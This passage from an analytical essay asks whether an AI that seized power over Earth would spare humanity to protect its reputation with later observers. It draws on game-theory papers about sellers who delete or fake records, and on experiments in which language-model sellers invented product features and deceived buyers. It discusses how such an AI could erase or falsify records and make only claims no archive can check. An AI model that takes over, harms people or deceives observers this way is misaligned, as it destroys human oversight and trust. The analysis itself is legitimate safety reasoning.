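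Suppose *m* and *L* are each 1%, so their product is one in 10,000, and *f* is zero, the least favourable case for kindness. The table shows how much discriminating power the observer would need, including under Turchin's higher estimate of the cost.

| What the AI pays for | Cost as a share of its resources | Discriminating power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing humanity, on Turchin's estimate | A millionth | 1 in 100 |
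| Keeping people physically alive, on Greenblatt's upper figure | A billionth | 1 in 100,000 |
| Keeping people as uploads, on Greenblatt's estimate | A trillionth | 1 in 100 million |

Even a poor judge could reach the discriminating power of one in 100,000 that the AI needs to prefer kindness. A kind AI would leave the weak record described earlier 95% of the time, and a cruel one could fake it 90% of the time. An observer who condemned every AI without such a record would condemn 10% of cruel AIs and 5% of kind ones. The difference gives the observer a discriminating power of 0.05, which is 5,000 times what is needed.

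But such weak evidence might not change what an observer does. An observer that starts from even odds will be 51% confident that the AI was kind if it finds the record and 33% confident if it doesn't. The record therefore affects its decision only if the confidence it requires to deal with the AI lies between 33% and 51%. An observer that requires only 20% would deal with the AI either way, and one that requires 60% would refuse either way.

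The argument still partly holds because the AI won't know that standard in advance. If it considers every standard from 0% to 100% equally likely, kindness lowers its chance of condemnation by about 0.9 percentage points, which is still 900 times the reduction it needs.

The figures for *m* and *L* are a bigger weakness, since 1% is only a guess. If each were one in 100,000, their product would be one ten-billionth, and a cost of one billionth would be too high even with a perfect observer.

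Being kind could also require an AI to give up much more than a billionth of the universe. Greenblatt mentions that several AIs might be racing to expand and unable to agree to slow down. An AI that paused to protect people could then lose a substantial share of the universe to its competitors. If it lost 1%, the loss would be 100 times *m* × *L*.

He also considers an AI so impatient that it would lose much more than a millionth of what it values if it were delayed by a month. Such impatience would also make the observer's verdict matter less, because the observer may be hundreds of millions of years away. If an AI values each year's resources one part in a million less than the previous year's, a loss 100 million years from now counts for about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the same loss today. A verdict that distant would not lead this AI to make even a tiny sacrifice to spare others.

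### Whether a billionth is a small amount

One of Greenblatt's readers objected that if preserving Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, "it's still an entire galaxy". The reader gave the example of someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05. They won't spend 1% of their fruit budget on apples, because every dollar is better spent on peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly likes having humans around may always like something else more. Another reader estimated that the matter needed to keep one person comfortable could instead do about 10³⁹ computations a second. All of today's computers combined would need around 3 billion years to match one second of that.

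Greenblatt replied that he uses "slight caring" to mean being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that is. He thinks this is a fairly natural kind of motive. He suggests that even people who try to maximise total welfare probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI caring only about how matter ends up arranged would not spare humans for this reason.

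The objection has much less force against the argument from later observers, which doesn't require the AI to care about humans. The AI would give up galaxies by being kind, but it would also lose galaxies if an observer condemned it. Suppose it could reach a billion galaxies and would lose 1% of them, or ten million, if condemned. With a 1% chance of an observer, the expected loss at stake is 100,000 galaxies. If kindness lowers the chance that an observer would condemn the AI by more than one in 100,000, it saves more than one galaxy on average, so even an AI that begrudges every galaxy should give one up to be kind.

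In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated about a 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to keep humans alive. He included deals with aliens the AIs later meet and deals with agents they never meet but whose choices they can predict. The estimate assumes that the AIs care about the second kind of deal and that nobody offers more for a different outcome. It doesn't explicitly allow for trading partners who can't check whether the AI did what it agreed to do. A partner who can predict the AI's decision may not need to check, but an alien who arrives later and offers something in return for humanity's survival does.

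### Sellers who can delete their bad reviews

Reputation usually builds up over many dealings, and economists have studied what happens to it when the person being judged can remove records of the bad ones. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a seller on an online platform who can get reviews deleted by bribing or threatening customers. In each round, the seller supplies good or bad products, and a new customer decides whether to buy a large or a small quantity. Illustrative payoffs are as follows.

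| | Customer buys a lot | Customer buys a little |
|---|---|---|
| Seller supplies good products | Seller 1, customer 1 | Seller −0.5, customer 0.6 |
| Seller supplies bad products | Seller 1.5, customer −0.6 | Seller 0, customer 0 |

Whatever the customer does, the seller earns 0.5 more by supplying bad products. Buying a lot is the customer's best choice only if the chance of good products is at least 60%. After each round, the seller can pay, say, 0.1 to erase that round's entry from its record. Later customers see the remaining entries, but they don't know how many the seller has erased or how long it has been in business.

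Honest sellers always supply good products and never erase anything. Opportunistic sellers do whatever earns them the most. If nobody could erase entries, a patient opportunist could earn close to 1 per round by imitating an honest seller for as long as necessary.

If customers know a seller is opportunistic and can cheaply erase evidence of bad products, they never trust it. If they did reward a long good record, a seller whose record was nearly as good as it could get would gain almost nothing from another good sale, so it would supply bad products and erase the evidence. Customers would expect this and buy little from sellers with the best records, which would remove the reward for building one.

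An opportunist can do better if customers think it might be honest, because a longer good record then makes it look more honest. But it will build only so long a record. It can always supply bad products, pay 0.1 to erase the entry, and keep its present standing, so each good sale has to improve its prospects noticeably, and they can't improve indefinitely. If it values each round at 99% of the one before, Pei's formula gives a limit of 375 good entries. (The 1% reduction covers both impatience and the risk of going out of business.)

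Customers may require a much longer record before they are convinced. If sellers stay in business for 10,000 rounds on average, most honest ones have thousands of entries. A seller with only 50 could be a new honest one or an old opportunist who has erased the rest, so each extra entry adds little to its reputation. If half of all sellers are honest, an opportunist who always erased its bad sales would need over 4,000 good entries before customers were certain it was honest.

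No opportunist will build 4,000 entries if it stops being worthwhile after 375. Pei shows that opportunists must therefore sometimes give themselves away at the very start, by supplying bad products and leaving the entry in place. This makes the sellers who still have clean records look more trustworthy. But an opportunist would reveal itself only if it had almost nothing to gain from pretending. If *c* is the cost of erasing an entry and δ is the value of the next round relative to this one, its average payoff per round is at most:

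(1 − δ) × *c* ÷ δ

With the numbers above, this is about 0.001, compared with 1 for a seller whom customers fully trust. Honest sellers with the same costs earn no more than this on average, because an opportunist could copy everything they do.

Opportunists still have some reason to behave well. Those with short, clean records sometimes supply good products, and any that reached the end of the process would do better than an honest seller everybody trusts. But as sellers live longer, the share of an opportunist's sales that are good falls toward zero.

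Erasing entries is also a fairly mild way to corrupt a record. Pei notes that a seller that could cheaply change a bad entry into a good one would never supply good products, because it could get the same record for less.

Honest sellers can't easily solve the problem by showing less. In the paper's first draft, Pei considered what would happen if they committed to revealing only part of their records. If sellers live long enough, this leaves an opportunist no better off than if nobody had a record, so the commitment helps only if customers are already willing to trust strangers.

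### Many sales and one planet

Customers in Pei's model judge thousands of small acts, but an AI on Earth has only one set of creators to spare, so the argument about 375 and 4,000 entries doesn't apply directly. It might apply to how the AI treats people from year to year, if the AI can delete its worst years from the record, or to how it treats other weak species it meets later.

The model also depends on customers not knowing how old the seller is, which lets an old opportunist pass for a young honest seller. Old light could reveal roughly when the takeover happened. If the AI has ruled for 500 years and has records for only 200 of them, an observer knows that 300 years are missing. Records also get lost by accident, so the gap would not prove cruelty, but it would make deleting records without replacing them riskier. The AI would then have more reason to fill the gap with false records.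 In Pei's model, good behaviour collapses completely when sellers can do that easily.

An AI might be far more patient than an ordinary seller, which could help reputation survive. Pei's strongest result requires sellers to live very long relative to their patience. An extremely patient seller can also earn a high payoff in some outcomes if customers initially think it is very probably honest. An AI that plans for billions of years could be that patient. But observers would also have to believe beforehand that most AIs treat their creators well, and people who worry about superintelligence tend to expect the opposite.

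Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studied a case closer to a galaxy full of AIs. Members of a large population meet in pairs, look at each other's records, and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In any single meeting, a member gains more by cheating. Everyone can edit their own record, and nobody is committed to honesty. If members can erase entries, those who live long enough almost never cooperate.

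Agents also almost never cooperate when they can add false entries but can't erase any, as long as genuine entries are sometimes wrong. An agent that can add entries could give itself tomorrow's record today, so its prospects never improve with time, and it cooperates only to avoid a sharp fall in them. But if good conduct is sometimes recorded as bad by mistake, its prospects fall anyway, until it has too little left to lose to keep cooperating.

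Reputation can still support cooperation when people add false praise to their own records, as long as the genuine entries are always accurate and nobody can remove a bad one. Everyone can then cooperate by refusing to help anyone whose record contains an act of cheating, however much praise it also contains.

For an AI, that bad entry could be a recording of a massacre in an archive it can't reach. The AI could broadcast any number of favorable diaries, but the recording would remain. The exception also requires the archive to show every serious act of cruelty and never mistake an accident for one. Telescopes at interstellar distances would miss nearly everything that happens indoors or under cloud.

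### Scores that leave out undetected lies

A record can also mislead observers when nobody deletes anything, because it leaves out offences that nobody discovered. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, modelled a seller of refurbished phones who knows which ones are faulty. Admitting that a phone is faulty raises the seller's public honesty score, getting caught in a lie lowers it, and an undetected lie leaves it unchanged.

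Let *u* be the share of faulty phones that the seller lies about, and *d* the share of lies that come to light. If both stay constant, the score settles at:

score = (1 − *u*) ÷ (1 − *u* + *d* × *u*)

| How often the seller lies | True honesty | Score if 30% of lies come to light | Score if 5% of lies come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 95% |
| 65% | 35% | 64% | 92% |
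| 90% | 10% | 27% | 69% |

In the main example, 30% of phones are good and 30% of lies are discovered. If buyers take the score at face value, a seller who chooses its lying rate well makes a sale in about 42% of rounds. A seller who is always honest makes a sale in 30% of rounds, so managing the score increases sales by 41%.

This gain disappears if buyers know the detection rate, because they can work out the true lying rate from the score. The seller then does best either by always being honest or by always lying. Always lying is better if buyers have more to gain from a good phone than to lose from a faulty one, because they will then buy even from a seller they know to be a liar.

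An alien eager to trade might be in the same position as those buyers. It could know that AIs fake their records and still decide that a deal was worth the risk. If it made the same offer to every AI, none of them would gain anything by being kind.

To make the correction, an observer also has to know what share of lies is discovered, which is especially hard to estimate when the liar may be a superintelligence. Suppose an AI lies half the time and only 5% of its lies are discovered, but the observer believes that half of them are. The AI's score is 95%, so the observer concludes that it lies about 9% of the time.

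Arcaklioglu and Eksin also asked whether the seller could gain by repeatedly building up trust and then exploiting it. When the score changes slowly, such cycles earn no more than keeping it at the best steady level. They can be worthwhile if demand is seasonal, because the seller can save its lies for the busy season. These results concern average sales over a very long time, so a single betrayal barely affects them. But a single betrayal might be almost all that matters to an AI that needed an alien's trust only once, for one enormous deal.

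### Evidence from markets

Data from real markets suggest that a good reputation can support a seller's own claims, at least for cheap goods. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) analyses 960,029 fixed-price eBay listings of Pokémon trading cards. A card's value depends on its condition, which buyers can't verify from a listing. Sellers had paid an outside company to grade the card in 4% of the listings, graded it themselves for free in 33%, and made no claim about its quality in 63%.

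Sellers with better reputations were more likely to grade their own cards and less likely to use a grading company. Sellers of all kinds relied more on the companies for expensive cards. Among seller-graded cards that sold, a one-unit rise in the seller's reputation score went with a price about 8% higher relative to the card's market value. Among company-graded cards that sold, the same rise went with a price about 7% lower. Kido and Ohtsubo expected reputation to make no difference to company-graded cards and can't readily explain the lower prices.

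They explain the main pattern with a model in which a false claim damages the seller's reputation. Let *V* be the value of a good card, *R* the seller's reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, *p* the chance that a card with no claim attached is good, and *h* the harm that a detected lie would do to a seller with a perfect reputation. Sellers have no reason to lie about their cards as long as:

*V* < *h* × *R* ÷ (1 − *p*)

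With *h* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.3, buyers can fully trust a seller with a perfect reputation on cards worth up to 0.71 in the model's units. For a seller with half that reputation, the limit is 0.36. Above the limit, the seller gains more by lying than the reputation is worth, so buyers should discount the claim or ask for an outside grade.

An AI that has just met its first aliens has no reputation with them, so *R* is about zero, and its claim concerns the fate of a whole species. By this reasoning, the aliens should ask for an outside certificate rather than take its word for anything important. After a takeover, only a rival or some other recorder beyond the AI's control could provide one. Card buyers can also look at the card when it arrives and complain if the seller lied, which the aliens may not be able to do.

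In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write product listings in a simulated market where buyers preferred products with more attractive features. The models were told to be honest, but under competitive pressure they still invented features, with fabrication rates between 63% and 80%, depending on the model.

The researchers then lowered a seller's rating when the seller received more complaints than honest sellers get by mistake. Highly rated sellers lost more for each extra complaint, because buyers check their claims less carefully. A seller whose rating fell also received a short reminder to reconsider what might have caused the drop. All the models then invented features much less. Sellers in a comparison group, whose ratings stayed high whatever they did, went on inventing them. Simply telling the sellers about the rating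 rule didn't produce the same self-correction.

The platform in this experiment never knew which claims were true, which is encouraging for an observer who can't find out exactly what happened on Earth. But buyers were free to complain to the platform, and sellers couldn't delete their complaints. If an AI has killed its creators, they can't complain, and if it has imprisoned them, it can stop their complaints from leaving the planet.

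Deposits might work better than reputation alone. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played both the buyers and the sellers. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. When ratings were the only safeguard, sellers exploited them and misrepresented their goods. Sellers deceived buyers less when they could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer paid a fixed fee to challenge the claim and it was false.

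Suppose good products sell for 10 and cost 6 to make, while bad ones cost 2. An honest seller earns 4, and one who passes off bad products as good earns 8. If the dishonest seller also loses a deposit of 5, it earns only 3, which is less than the honest seller earns.

A visitor to Earth could ask the AI for something valuable as a deposit and return it only if later checks supported the AI's account. For example, the AI might claim that a certain city was busy and brightly lit throughout the century after the takeover. If a civilization 100 light-years away had been watching that city, the visitor could send it a question and receive a reply 200 years later. The AI would risk losing its deposit on any claim that an archive beyond its reach might contradict. The visitor would have to choose the questions, because otherwise the AI could avoid the risk by making only claims that no distant archive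 could check, such as claims about how it treated people indoors.
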